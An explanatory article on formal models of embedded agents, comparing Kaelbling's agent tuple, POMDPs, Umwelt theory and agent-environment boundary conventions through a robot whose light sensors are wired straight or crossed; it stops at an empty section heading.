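# Formal models of embedded agents, and whether agents can be distinguished by how they receive inputs

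## What is an embedded agent, and how is one written down?

An embedded agent is a system that repeatedly receives inputs from a world and acts on that world while it runs. Examples range from thermostats to mobile robots. Researchers in robotics, artificial intelligence and automata theory (the study of abstract machines that move from state to state) describe such agents with a few sets and functions, so that they can compare designs and prove things about them. One of these functions maps each state of the world to the signal the agent receives. Designers mostly take this function as given. But two robots can run the same program and hold the same data in memory, yet have different sensor wiring, and it isn't obvious whether that makes them different agents, or who could notice the difference.

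### Two senses of "embedded"

The older sense of the term comes from engineering. In *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990) used "embedded systems" to mean computers linked to the outside world through sensors and effectors (the parts a system acts with, such as wheels or grippers). A November 1989 paper in their appendices models the physical environment and the agent as two interacting automata, each with its own state, which changes in response to signals from the other. *Embedded and Simulated Agents*, a section of a textbook on computational agents, uses "embedded" slightly more narrowly, for agents that run in the real world rather than with a simulated body and environment, though this distinction doesn't affect the mathematics.

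The newer sense comes from agent foundations, the theoretical study of what an agent is. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) introduce it in *Embedded Agency* with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He observes the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold the entire game in his mind. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She is smaller than it and made of the same kind of parts, she can reason about herself and change herself, and she has no well-defined input and output channels. Demski and Garrabrant reserve "embedded" for agents like Emmy and call agents like Alexei "dualistic". Their main example of a dualistic agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which exchanges actions, observations and rewards with an environment it is not part of.

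So the two senses are further apart than the shared word suggests. A robot that counts as embedded for Rosenschein and Kaelbling has a definite set of inputs and a definite set of actions, and its designer describes it separately from the room it drives around in. By Demski and Garrabrant's criteria that description is dualistic. (The robot itself, being a lump of metal in a room, is embedded either way. The disagreement is over how to describe it.)

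Both senses are in use now. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) treats the environment as a computation that also simulates the agent, which is Emmy's situation in computer science terms. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that research on single learning agents typically assumes a clean separation between agent and environment, with well-defined channels, and gives a case where this assumption fails. When one AIXI shares a world with another, the true environment is outside the class of environments that AIXI considers.

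Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) use both pictures in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*. They start from an interface, which consists of a finite set of actions and a finite set of observations. A model of the environment predicts observations from actions, a model of the agent predicts actions from observations, and a joint model predicts the single stream that the agent and environment produce together. They cite embedded agency as the inspiration for the joint model.

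The choice can matter a good deal, as their example shows. The environment is a hidden bit. One action resets the bit by a fair coin flip, the other holds it fixed, and the agent gets a noisy reading of it. A model of this environment that covers every possible sequence of actions needs infinitely many states, because longer and longer runs of "hold" keep producing new degrees of confidence about the bit. But if the environment is coupled to a controller with three memory states that never holds the bit more than twice in a row, a model of the joint stream needs only finitely many states.

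The engineer's sense of "embedded" is the better place to start because it has a complete notation. That notation includes an input function, which makes it easier to state the difficulties that arise when an agent is made of parts of the world.

### The world and the agent

Leslie Kaelbling set out the notation in October 1989, in a paper that Rosenschein and Kaelbling include in their report. The world, for her, is everything outside the agent, and that can include people and other robots. She models it as a triple (S, A, W):

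- S is the set of states that the world can be in.
- A is the set of actions that the agent can perform.
- W is the transition function. It takes the current state and an action and gives the next state, so it maps S × A into S.

Once the world is fixed, the agent is a 4-tuple (Y, I, R, B):

- Y is the set of inputs that the agent can receive. Kaelbling writes it as a script I, and the letter Y avoids confusion with the next item.
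- I is the input function, from S to Y. It determines which input the agent receives in each state of the world.
- R is the reinforcement function, from S to the real numbers. It measures how well the agent is doing.
- B is the behaviour. It maps the stream of inputs received so far to an action, so its domain is Y*, the set of all finite sequences of inputs.

World and agent run in lockstep. One cycle, at time t, goes like this:

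1. The world is in some state s(t).
2. The input function turns that state into an input, y(t) = I(s(t)), and the reinforcement function turns it into a number, r(t) = R(s(t)).
3. The behaviour picks an action from the inputs so far, a(t) = B(y(0), …, y(t)).
4. The transition function combines the old state with the action to give the new state, s(t+1) = W(s(t), a(t)), and the cycle starts again.

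The behaviour B depends on the state only through I. Since I need not be one-to-one, several states may give the same input.

Kaelbling's division between agent and world is not the only possible one. The reinforcement function is in the agent's tuple although it reads the state of the world directly, and its place there is debatable. The agent also has an input function but no output function, so W receives exactly the action that B produces. Faults in the effectors therefore have to be modelled outside the agent, and Kaelbling puts them in the world. Suppose a motor misfires with probability p, making the robot perform ν(a) when the agent intends a. Kaelbling leaves the agent's tuple unchanged and replaces W with a probabilistic transition function, which leads from state s to W(s, a) with probability 1 − p and to W(s, ν(a)) with probability p.

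Taken literally, this means that a robot with crossed motor wires (p = 1, with ν exchanging left and right) is the same agent in a different world, while a robot with crossed sensor wires is a different agent in the same world. Someone watching the two robots drive might not see why only the sensor fault should change the agent.

Kaelbling didn't need to worry about this because she had a different goal. *A Formal Framework for Learning in Embedded Systems* (Kaelbling, 1989), the conference version of her work, describes the programmer's problem as choosing a behaviour when all the other parameters of the agent and environment, including the input function I, are fixed. Asking whether agents differ by how they receive inputs instead means holding the program constant and varying I.

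### The straight robot and the crossed robot

Kaelbling's example is a robot with two wheels and two light sensors. It can stop, go forward, go backward, turn left or turn right. It can detect whether the left sensor receives more light, the right sensor receives more, or both receive roughly the same amount. Reinforcement is high when the average light across the two sensors has increased since the previous instant. She says the best policy is to turn toward the brighter side and to go forward when the two sides match.

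The version below is a simplification, constructed for illustration. A light stands so far away that driving does not change its direction, and only that direction matters: the light is ahead of the robot, to its left, behind it or to its right. These are the four states in S. The robot has three actions: turn left by 90 degrees, turn right by 90 degrees, and forward, which leaves the direction of the light as it was. It has three possible inputs: L when the left side is brighter, R when the right side is brighter, and E when the two are equal. A light directly behind makes the sides equal just as a light directly ahead does, so both states give E. (The input R is only a label for "right" and has nothing to do with the reinforcement function R.)

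Reinforcement is +1 when the light is ahead, −1 when it is behind and 0 otherwise. For Kaelbling's robot, reinforcement depends instead on a change in brightness. A function of the current world state can compute that only if the state also records the previous brightness. Using the light's direction avoids having to add that record to the state.

The program has three lines. On L, turn left; on R, turn right; on E, go forward.

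The straight robot has its sensors connected in the ordinary way. The crossed robot has the same program, actions and reinforcement function, but its left and right sensor signals are swapped, so a light on the left produces the input R and a light on the right produces L. The middle columns of the table give the transition function W, where each entry is the new direction of the light. The columns after them show what each robot receives.

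| Light is | after turn left | after turn right | after forward | Reinforcement | Straight robot's input | Crossed robot's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ahead | right | left | ahead | +1 | E | E |
| left | ahead | behind | left | 0 | L | R |
| behind | left | right | behind | −1 | E | E |
| right | behind | ahead | right | 0 | R | L |

If both robots start with the light on the right, the straight robot receives R and turns right, which brings the light ahead. From then on it receives E, drives forward and collects +1 on every cycle. The crossed robot receives L and turns left, which puts the light behind it. From then on it also receives E and drives forward, but it collects −1 on every cycle.

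In Kaelbling's notation, the two robots have the same Y, R and B and the same world (S, A, W), and differ only in I. They have practically no memory, so their internal states are trivially the same.

### Adding memory

A behaviour defined on whole streams of inputs is convenient in a proof and hopeless as a blueprint, since no real machine looks up its entire past on every cycle. Machines keep a summary. Call it the internal state m, an element of a set M of possible internal states. The agent then needs an initial state m₀, an update rule u that produces the next internal state, and an action rule e that picks an action from the internal state and the current input:

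a(t) = e(m(t), y(t)) and m(t+1) = u(m(t), y(t)).

One bit of memory is enough to change what the robot can do. Let m start at 0, and let u set it to 1 after the first cycle, whatever happens. Let e follow the three-line program with one exception: if m is 0 and the input is E, turn left. Suppose the straight robot's sensors feed this new program and the light starts behind the robot. The robot receives E and turns left, which puts the light on its left. It then receives L and turns left again, which puts the light ahead. The three-line program would have left it stuck with the light behind it. If the light starts ahead, the robot wastes two cycles turning away and back, then drives on as before. Kaelbling notes more generally that internal state may allow an agent to discriminate among more states of the world and so obtain more reinforcement. The running example keeps the program without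 memory.

An agent with memory still fits the original definition. In *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge uses a model close to Kaelbling's, in which "see" maps environment states to percepts, "next" updates the internal state, and "action" picks what to do. He observes that agents with state are no more powerful than agents defined directly on their history, because every agent with state can be turned into an equivalent one defined on history. Starting from m₀ and applying u to each input in turn determines every internal state, and therefore the latest action. The agent is thus a function from input streams to actions, which is what B is. The one-bit robot's B gives "turn left" for the stream E but "forward" for the stream E, R, E. Any B can also be turned into an agent with state by letting m be a complete record of the inputs so far, though that memory grows without limit.

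The two models differ in when the agent updates its state. Wooldridge's agent updates its state first and then acts on the updated state, while Kaelbling's acts on the old state and the current input, then updates. The difference isn't substantive, because e can compute Wooldridge's update internally before it selects the action.

The word "perception" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In the November 1989 paper, Rosenschein and Kaelbling use it for the initial state and the update rule, which are inside the agent. Wooldridge uses it for the function "see", which plays the role of the input function I. The straight and crossed robots have the same perception in Rosenschein and Kaelbling's sense but different perception in Wooldridge's.

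### Agents that learn

Kaelbling introduced internal state mainly for the sake of learning. She uses "learning behaviour" to mean a program whose internal state changes with experience until, if all goes well, its actions suit the world it is in. She sees no fundamental difference between learning and merely having memory, because describing a program as learning is one way of viewing a program with state, in which parts of that state eventually settle.

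Such a program needs the reinforcement value as well as the ordinary input, so the update rule takes more arguments. Kaelbling, in *Associative Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper, gives the standard form, in which u takes the internal state, the last input, the last action and the reinforcement received. With m for the internal state (she writes s, which here stands for a state of the world), the general loop is:

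```
m := m₀
loop
    y := input
    a := e(m, y)
    output a
    r := reinforcement
    m := u(m, y, a, r)
```

The world changes between the third and fourth lines of the loop's body, so r measures the state that the action led to.

The same paper fills in the loop with an algorithm called interval estimation. In its simplest form the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, reinforcement is either 0 or 1, and there are no other inputs. The internal state is four counters: for each action a, the number of times n that the agent has tried it and the number of times x that it paid off. The update rule adds 1 to n and r to x for the action just taken. The action rule computes, for each action, the upper end of a confidence interval on the probability that it pays off,

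ub(x, n) = [ x/n + z²/2n + (z/√n) · √( (x/n)(1 − x/n) + z²/4n ) ] / (1 + z²/n),

and takes the action with the higher value. The constant z sets the width of the intervals.

For example, suppose z is 2, action 0 has succeeded in 2 of 4 tries, and action 1 has succeeded in 10 of 16. Action 1 has the better record, 0.625 against 0.5. But the upper bounds are about 0.85 for action 0 and 0.82 for action 1, so the agent tries action 0 again. An action can have a high upper bound because it is good or because the agent has little information about it, and the rule does not need to distinguish the two cases.

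The simplest way to extend the algorithm to an agent with several possible inputs is to run a separate copy for each input. A robot like the one above would keep one set of counters for L, one for R and one for E. What it learned under one input would not affect what it did under another, which Kaelbling considers a serious weakness. The robot would also keep a set of counters for each input rather than for each state of the world, so it would record trials with the light ahead and trials with the light behind in the same set, the one for E.

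### When the input function drops out

Much of the later literature on learning agents has little on any of this because it models the agent as receiving the exact state of the world. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, presents nearly the same model. Their diagram of an agent and its environment includes the input function I, but their formal list of ingredients has only the states, the actions and the set of reinforcement signals. Until a late section on partial observability, they assume that I is the identity function, so the agent's input is the state itself. In their sample dialogue, the agent is told that it is in state 65 and has four possible actions. A behaviour is then just a policy, a map from states to actions.

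This simplification is sensible for a survey that is mainly about learning a good policy from delayed rewards, but it removes the question of whether agents can be distinguished by how they receive inputs. If every agent's input function is the identity, two agents in the same world cannot differ in their input functions, so there can be no crossed robot. A robot would also never confuse a light behind it with a light ahead.

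## What does an agent's input function hide from it?

When an input function sends several states of the world to the same input, the agent can't tell those states apart at that moment. The straight robot receives E whether the light is ahead or behind, and when the light is behind, its program drives it away from the light. How much this limits the agent depends on what it can remember and which actions it can take.

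### The sensor partition

Put all the states that produce the same input into one class. The robot's four states then fall into three classes, {ahead, behind}, {left} and {right}, and this grouping is the robot's sensor partition. LaValle (2020), in *11.1.1 Sensors*, a section of a textbook on planning, defines the classes as preimages. The preimage of an input y is the set of states that give y:

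H(y) = {s in S : I(s) = y}.

Each state gives exactly one input, so the classes cover S without overlapping. LaValle treats them as a rough indication of the sensor's resolution. A one-to-one sensor has a single state in every class, so its reading identifies the state. Much of the learning literature assumes the identity function, but any other one-to-one function would serve equally well. A null sensor gives the same reading in every state, so all the states are in one class. A sensor that reports only the sign of an integer lies in between, with one class each for the negative numbers, zero and the positive numbers.

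The crossed robot has the same sensor partition as the straight robot, but its wiring attaches the label R to the class {left} and the label L to the class {right}.

Noise can make the preimages overlap, so that they no longer form a partition. Suppose interference can shift the integer by one in either direction before the sign sensor reads it. A reading of 0 could then come from −1, 0 or 1, and a true 0 could produce any of the three readings.

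States can share a class without harm if the same action suits all of them. Sakcak, Weinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Minimally sufficient structures for information-feedback policies*, describe earlier work in robotics on "action-based" sensors, which group states this way so that a robot can act on its latest input alone. The robot's light sensors don't do this, because they give the same input whether the light is ahead or behind, and going forward is right only when it is ahead.

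### Inconsistent worlds

Kaelbling counts noise among the most difficult problems for a learning agent. In the October 1989 paper she uses a broader term, inconsistency. A world is inconsistent for an agent if the agent can twice receive the same input and take the same action, but either the next states differ in reinforcement or the same string of later actions leads to different reinforcement.

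The robot's world is inconsistent on both counts. Going forward on E brings +1 if the light is ahead and −1 if it is behind. Turning left on E brings 0 in both cases, so the difference takes one more step to appear. A second left turn puts the light behind the robot if the light started ahead, and ahead if it started behind.

Kaelbling lists four sources of inconsistency:

- The agent discriminates poorly. Its input function is not one-to-one, and the states that share an input respond differently to its actions.
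- The agent has faulty sensors. Some of the time the world is in state s but the agent receives the input that belongs to another state.
- The agent has faulty effectors, which sometimes perform a different action from the one intended.
- The world itself has a probabilistic transition function.

She adds that for faulty sensors and effectors, the modeller has to specify the kind of error as well as how often it happens. The crossed robot's wiring is a fault in the everyday sense, but it doesn't make the world more inconsistent, because a swap that happens every time is just another input function. If the swap happened at random half the time, L and R would be useless.

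### Rewriting the world in terms of inputs

If the faults are not malicious, Kaelbling reduces all four cases to one by replacing the original world with a new one whose states are the agent's inputs and whose transition function W′ is probabilistic. A probabilistic world already has such a function, and faulty effectors only add a chance that the transition follows the wrong action. Faulty sensors require a random step before and after the ordinary transition. The first step goes from the world's apparent state to its actual state. Then the action takes effect, and the last step goes from the new actual state to the new apparent state.

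Poor discrimination works in a similar way. For each input y, take the states in H(y) and the probability p(s | y) that the world is in each of them when the agent receives y. Apply the action to each state, and convert the results back into inputs:

W′(y, a)(y′) = the sum of p(s | y) over all s in H(y) for which I(W(s, a)) = y′.

Suppose the straight robot runs the three-line program and the light is equally likely to start in any of the four directions. After one cycle, the light is ahead if it started ahead, on the left or on the right, and it is still behind if it started behind. From then on the robot always receives E, and the light is ahead with probability 0.75 and behind with probability 0.25. The table gives the rewritten transitions from E.

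| Action on E | If ahead (0.75), next input | If behind (0.25), next input | Rewritten transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| turn left | R | L | R with 0.75, L with 0.25 |
| turn right | L | R | L with 0.75, R with 0.25 |
| forward | E | E | E with 1 |

The rewritten world has an input E in place of "ahead" and "behind", and a left turn from E leads to R three times out of four. The expected reinforcement for going forward on E is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

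If the robot instead turns right on L and left on R, with the same world and sensors, lights that start at the side end up behind it. The light is then ahead with probability 0.25, every 0.75 in the table swaps with a 0.25, and the expected reinforcement for going forward on E drops to −0.5. So the numbers in W′ depend partly on the robot's own program, and a programmer who wants to use W′ to choose a behaviour can't calculate it without already having chosen one. Kaelbling acknowledges this problem for both faulty sensors and poor discrimination, and says that its general form leads to a very complex optimisation problem outside the scope of her paper.

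The rewritten world also loses information even when the behaviour is fixed. When a robot has just received L and turned left, the light is certainly ahead, but the rewritten world still assigns that E a 0.25 chance of "behind". The probabilities are right on average over the robot's possible histories but may be wrong for its actual history.

Kaelbling avoids the difficulty by restricting the rest of the paper to worlds that are "globally consistent" for the agent, which means that the expected reinforcement for each input and action is constant. Outcomes may still vary at random around that average, but the condition rules out variation that the agent can't detect and that would affect its choice of action. If the inputs are treated as the states, the condition amounts to requiring a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state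 and action. She also assumes that the world stays consistent when the agent's behaviour changes. The robot's world violates all of these assumptions. Assuming global consistency is reasonable in a paper that compares learning algorithms, but it excludes the cases in which the input function hides something important.

### What memory recovers

Past inputs and actions can often separate states that the current input does not. As Sakcak and colleagues point out, a sequence of world states produces only one history of actions and inputs, but a history may fit several sequences of world states. The history "E, forward, E, forward, E" fits a light that was ahead throughout and a light that was behind throughout, and more of the same will never settle it. A turn settles it at once, which is how the robot with one bit of memory finds a light that starts behind it:

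| Cycle | Input | Directions that fit the history | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | E | ahead or behind | turn left |
| 1 | L | left | turn left |
| 2 | E | ahead | forward |

Had the light started ahead, the input on cycle 1 would have been R. The robot receives E on cycle 0 and again on cycle 2, and the right action differs, so no program that looks only at the current input could produce this sequence. (A learning robot could also use the reinforcement value, which is +1 or −1 here, but the three-line program has no access to it.)

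The robot does this without storing the direction of the light. Sakcak and colleagues argue more generally that keeping track of the world and choosing actions are different tasks, and that to choose actions, an agent only needs to distinguish situations that call for different actions. They show that, under mild assumptions, each policy defined on complete histories has a unique smallest internal system that can carry it out.

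The standard way to describe a world with hidden states is now the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Operations researchers had developed it well before Kaelbling's 1989 paper. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, restate that work and connect it to related work in artificial intelligence. They write a POMDP as a tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O), where S and A are the states and actions as before, and T is the probabilistic version of the transition function W. R is the expected reward for each action in each state. Ω is the input set Y, and O gives the probability of each input for each action and resulting state s′. An ordinary input function I is the special case in which O gives the input I(s′) probability 1.

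This tuple puts the input function in the description of the problem, so the agent consists only of a policy and a state estimator, which plays the role of the update rule u. Crossing a robot's sensor wires therefore changes the problem but not the agent, whereas in Kaelbling's 1989 notation it changes the agent.

The state estimator maintains a belief state b, which is a probability for every state of the world. After action a and input o, the new probability of a state s′ is

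b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b),

where the sum runs over all states s, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of four squares in which the third is the goal. The agent can recognise the goal, but the other squares look identical. Moves east or west succeed with probability 0.9 and otherwise go the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is.

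Suppose the agent is equally likely to start on square 1, 2 or 4, moves east, and does not see the goal. It is now on square 1 only if its move failed from square 1 or 2, which has probability (0.1 + 0.1)/3 ≈ 0.067. It is on square 2 if its move succeeded from square 1, and on square 4 if it started there and hit the wall, each with probability 0.9/3 = 0.3. Dividing by the total gives probabilities of 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450 for squares 1 to 4. If the agent moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probabilities become 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent has received the same input each time, but it now has good reason to think it is at the east end.

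Once an agent has correctly computed its belief state, knowing more about its past actions and inputs wouldn't help it. The process over belief states is therefore a Markov decision process, unlike the process over raw inputs. The belief update also depends only on the action taken, not on the agent's policy, so the circularity disappears. But the agent needs an accurate model of the world and of its own sensors, and it has to work with a continuum of belief states even if the world has only two states.

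### What agents without memory can't do

Because state estimation takes so much computation, researchers have asked how well an agent could do without it. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) consider a world with two states that give the agent the same input. One action always leads to the first state, and the other always leads to the second. The agent receives a reward of R when its action changes the state and −R when it doesn't. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor below 1.

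| Policy | Total discounted reward | With R = 1 and γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy if the agent sees the state | R/(1 − γ) | 10 |
| Alternate between the two actions (worst case) | −R + γR/(1 − γ) | 8 |
| Choose each action with probability ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Always take the same action (best case) | R − γR/(1 − γ) | −8 |

As R increases, all these gaps grow without limit. Merging just two states can therefore make an agent without memory do arbitrarily worse, and choosing at random can be arbitrarily better than any fixed choice while still being arbitrarily worse than the optimum. Alternating does well, but Singh and colleagues reasonably exclude it from their search because the agent has to remember which action comes next.

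Randomness helps the light-seeking robot too. If the light is equally likely to start in any direction, no deterministic program without memory can average more than 0.5 per cycle in the long run. The three-line program gets +1 from three starting directions and −1 from the fourth. A program that always turns on E never gets stuck, but it turns away from the light every time it finds it. Suppose the robot instead turns left on E with probability 0.1 and otherwise goes forward. When the light is behind it, it takes ten cycles on average to escape. After that, the light is ahead about 91% of the time, so the robot averages about 0.91, compared with 1 for the robot with one bit of memory. A lower probability of turning would raise the long-run average but make the escape take longer.

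Singh and colleagues also find that when an agent can't see the full state, there may be no policy that maximises the value of every state at once, as there is when it can. On E, for example, going forward is best if the light is ahead and turning is best if it is behind, but a policy without memory has to treat the two cases alike. They recommend ranking policies by average reward per step.

Learning has the same problem that Kaelbling encountered in 1989. The Q-learning algorithm estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. If the agent can see the states, Q-learning converges to the right values however the agent explores, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state. Singh and colleagues prove that Q-learning still converges with hidden states if the agent explores by a fixed policy that tries every action. But the values it converges to depend on how often each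 input comes from each hidden state, which depends on how the agent behaved while it was learning.

These are worst cases, and agents often do better in practice. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites Littman's proof that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so probably no fast method works for every case. But it adds that memoryless policies perform fairly well in many partially observable worlds. The advantage of randomness is also less general than the two-state example might suggest. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) points to experiments by Cohen and Parmentier that cast doubt on this advantage, and suggests that it depends heavily on the structure of the set of inputs.

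### The part of the world an agent can reach

This leaves open how much an agent could find out with unlimited memory and the freedom to try any sequence of actions. Ay and Löhr (2016), in *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*, give a mathematical answer. They take the term Umwelt from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who used it for the world as a particular animal, such as a bee in a meadow, perceives and affects it.

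Ay and Löhr describe what an agent can discriminate by a collection of distinctions. A set of world states is a distinction if the agent can tell whether the current state is in it. The agent can also negate its answers and combine countably many of them with "or", so its distinctions form a σ-algebra, the basic object of measure theory. In a finite world, the σ-algebra holds no more information than the partition, because the distinctions are the unions of the partition's classes. The robot's three classes give 2³ = 8 distinctions, counting the empty set and the whole of S. In an infinite world, the σ-algebra can hold more information than the partition.

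They start with the distinctions the sensors make immediately, then add those the agent can make by acting and waiting. If some action leads from two states to states that are already distinct, the original two become distinct as well. This step repeats until nothing changes. For the robot, one round is enough. A left turn takes "ahead" to "right" and "behind" to "left", which the sensors separate, so all four directions become distinct. If the robot could only go forward, "ahead" and "behind" would never become distinct. The Umwelt therefore depends on the agent's actions as well as its sensors.

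This procedure requires knowledge of how the world works, which an agent may not have. Ay and Löhr therefore give a second definition from the agent's side. Two states are equivalent if every sequence of actions produces the same probabilities of sensor readings from both. In the robot's deterministic world the two definitions agree. In general the second gives a coarser grouping, as an example with five states and no choice of action demonstrates:

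- States 1, 4 and 5 give a reading of 0 or 1 with equal probability.
- State 2 always gives 0 and state 3 always gives 1.
- State 1 leads to 2 or 3 with equal probability. States 2, 3 and 4 lead to 4, and state 5 leads to itself.

The agent's readings from state 1, 4 or 5 onward are a series of fair coin flips. No amount of data could tell these three states apart, so the agent's classes are {1, 4, 5}, {2} and {3}. Someone who knows the transitions would put state 1 in a class of its own, because it leads to states 2 and 3, which differ from state 4.

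Ay and Löhr adopt the agent's version as their definition of the Umwelt, and their main theorem supports the choice. Under continuity and compactness conditions, which every finite world meets, one can change the world's transition function so that its dynamics depend only on the agent's classes, while every sequence of actions still produces the same readings. The construction picks one state from each class and makes every other state in the class behave like it. In the example, state 1 could be made to lead to state 4, as state 4 does. The result is a minimal world model that fits everything the agent could observe, though it may be wrong about the actual world in ways the agent could never discover.

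The definition covers what an agent could find out by some sequence of actions, even though its actual program may never try that sequence. A robot running the three-line program receives E forever whether the light starts ahead or behind, although its Umwelt includes both directions as separate states. Ay and Löhr note that when an agent without memory changes its policy, differences that were previously invisible can start to matter. Baltieri and colleagues find the same dependence on policy when they group histories instead of world states. They group two histories together if both give the same predictions for every future course of action, and the grouping can change once the environment is coupled to an agent that takes only some of those courses.

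Swapping the left and right signals doesn't change the classes in either definition, so the straight robot and the crossed robot have the same Umwelt, even though a light that starts to one side ends up in front of the first and behind the second.

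## What does it mean to distinguish two agents with the same internal state?

Whether the straight and crossed robots are two agents or one depends partly on what counts as part of an agent.

Suppose two agents in the same world (S, A, W) have the same input set Y, reinforcement function R, set M of possible internal states, update rule u and action rule e. At the moment of comparison, both are in the same internal state m. They differ only in their input functions, which give different inputs in at least one state of the world. The question is whether anyone can tell them apart.

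In Kaelbling's notation, two agents that differ only in I are different by definition, because I is part of the agent's tuple. But agents with different tuples can behave identically. Suppose a mechanic repairs the crossed robot by editing its program and leaving the wires alone, so that it turns right on L and left on R. The repaired robot differs from the straight robot in two entries, I and B, yet drives exactly as the straight robot does from every starting direction, while the unrepaired robot differs only in I and drives the wrong way. Comparing the tuples also doesn't show who could notice a difference. Whether the agents count as different depends, too, on Kaelbling's decision to put I in the agent, and many authors put it elsewhere.

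### Who owns the input function?

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) defines an agent by its policy, a function that chooses each action based on the history of earlier actions and inputs. The environment is a second function that takes this history and the newest action and gives the next input, or a probability distribution over it. Hutter describes both as Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. The agent writes its actions on one shared tape, and the environment writes the inputs on another. Each machine also has a work tape that the other can't read.

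This model treats the input function as part of the environment. If the world starts in state s(0), the environment's function applies W once for each action so far and then applies I to the result. Suppose the light starts on the right and each robot turns right twice. The light is then on the left, so the straight robot's environment returns L and the crossed robot's environment returns R. Both robots have the same three-line program as their policy, so under this convention they are the same agent in two different environments.

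Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) use the same convention in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*. Much like Baltieri and colleagues, they start from an interface of actions and observations. They then define an agent as any function from histories to probabilities of actions, and see no real distinction between an agent and a policy. This definition leaves out both internal state and the input function. Two robots that respond to every history in the same way are therefore the same agent, even if one stores a single bit and the other a complete record of its past. Asking about agents with the same internal state requires adding internal state back to the definition.

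Fusing I with W is optional. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian keep the input function separate, as a "perceptual filter", but make it part of the environment. They distinguish the agent function, which maps sequences of inputs to actions, from the program that implements it on a particular machine. A program has to implement the same agent function in every environment, whatever the filter, so rewiring the sensors can't change the agent function. This is slightly odd, because they also say that the machine connects the program to the environment, which seems to include sensor wiring. The POMDP tuple also leaves the input function out of the agent.

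Kaelbling's convention treats crossed sensor wires and crossed motor wires differently. It is tidier to count everything between the program and the room as part of the environment, so that both faults change the environment. But there is also a case for Kaelbling's division, which a remark by Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* helps to explain. In their paper, an agent turns a history that ends in an observation into an action, and an environment turns a history that ends in an action into an observation. If actions and observations swap roles, every agent becomes an environment and vice versa.

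Kaelbling places faults in the agent's output in the world, which receives that output. From the environment's side, a crossed sensor wire is a fault in the environment's output, so the same rule places it in the agent. Her division is therefore more symmetric than it looks, because the agent and the environment each include the channel through which they receive signals.

Because of the symmetry, these definitions also don't identify which of the two functions is the agent. Hutter noticed this in 2003, and says that reward partly removes the symmetry, because the agent has to learn from its rewards and the environment doesn't have to learn. The straight and crossed robots have the same reinforcement function, though whether it belongs to the agent, the input or the world is a separate problem.

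### Does the convention matter?

Moving the input function across the boundary between agent and environment doesn't change what any robot does, but it can change what is true of "the agent". *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows this for programs that learn to play video games from the screen. Programmers commonly shrink the high-resolution picture before the learning algorithm receives it, and one can count this step as part of the environment or as part of the agent. For many algorithms the choice doesn't affect behaviour, but it generally changes the optimal value function, which gives the best achievable long-run reward for each state and action.

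Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations and one available action, which earns 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. The learner can't tell the situations apart, so it can only estimate 0.5 for both. If we describe the agent as merging the two situations, the true values are 1 and 0, so the estimate is wrong in both. If we describe the environment as merging them, there is a single situation whose reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability, and 0.5 is exactly right. A standard theorem guarantees an average reward of 0.5 under the second description but only −0.5 under the first, which is useless because the reward is never below 0.

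In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries. They borrow Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on the activity. They find it natural to conclude that each boundary gives a different agent, and they call the choice of boundary arbitrary.

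The choice of whether to count the sensors as part of the agent doesn't seem entirely arbitrary. Someone who wants to run one program on many machines has a good reason to leave them out, and someone who wants to compare sensors has a good reason to include them. But neither reason affects whether an observer could tell the straight robot from the crossed one. "Two agents in one world" and "one agent in two environments" describe the same pair of machines.

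### Keeping memory and sensors apart

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an essay on how agents might reason about themselves, has a notation that avoids the ownership dispute. It assumes a "Cartesian" boundary, a clean split between agent and environment like the one in Demski and Garrabrant's dualistic agents. The model is a POMDP with the reward function and discount rate removed and internal states added. It has seven parts, (E, O, I, A, observe, orient, execute), and some of its letters clash with the ones used so far:

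| Part of the model | What it is | Symbol used so far |
|---|---|---|
| E | set of environmental states | S |
| O | set of observations | Y |
| I | set of internal states | M |
| A | set of actions | A |
| observe | gives an observation for the environment's state | input function I |
| orient | gives the next internal state from an observation and the current internal state | update rule u |
| execute | gives the next environmental state from the current one and an action | transition function W |

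All three maps may be probabilistic, and "observe" may also depend on the latest action. An eighth part, "decide", picks an action based on the internal state. In these terms, the question is about two agents that have the same internal states, "orient", "decide" and "execute", and differ only in "observe". Because the tuple covers both sides of the boundary, nobody has to say which side "observe" is on.

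The essay also describes twitch-bot, an agent that can twitch or not twitch but has no sensors. Its only possible observation is the empty one, so there is only one possible "observe" map, and two twitch-bots can't differ in how they receive inputs.

In a Cartesian world model, "Decide" takes the internal state as input but not the current observation, whereas Kaelbling's action rule e uses both. To run the three-line program in such a model, a light-seeking robot must first copy L, R or E into memory and then act on the copy. The internal states of the straight and crossed robots were trivially the same before, but now they differ whenever the robots face the same light from the side. The hardware is unchanged, and the only difference is that the latest input now counts as something the robot has stored.

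### Three readings of "same internal state"

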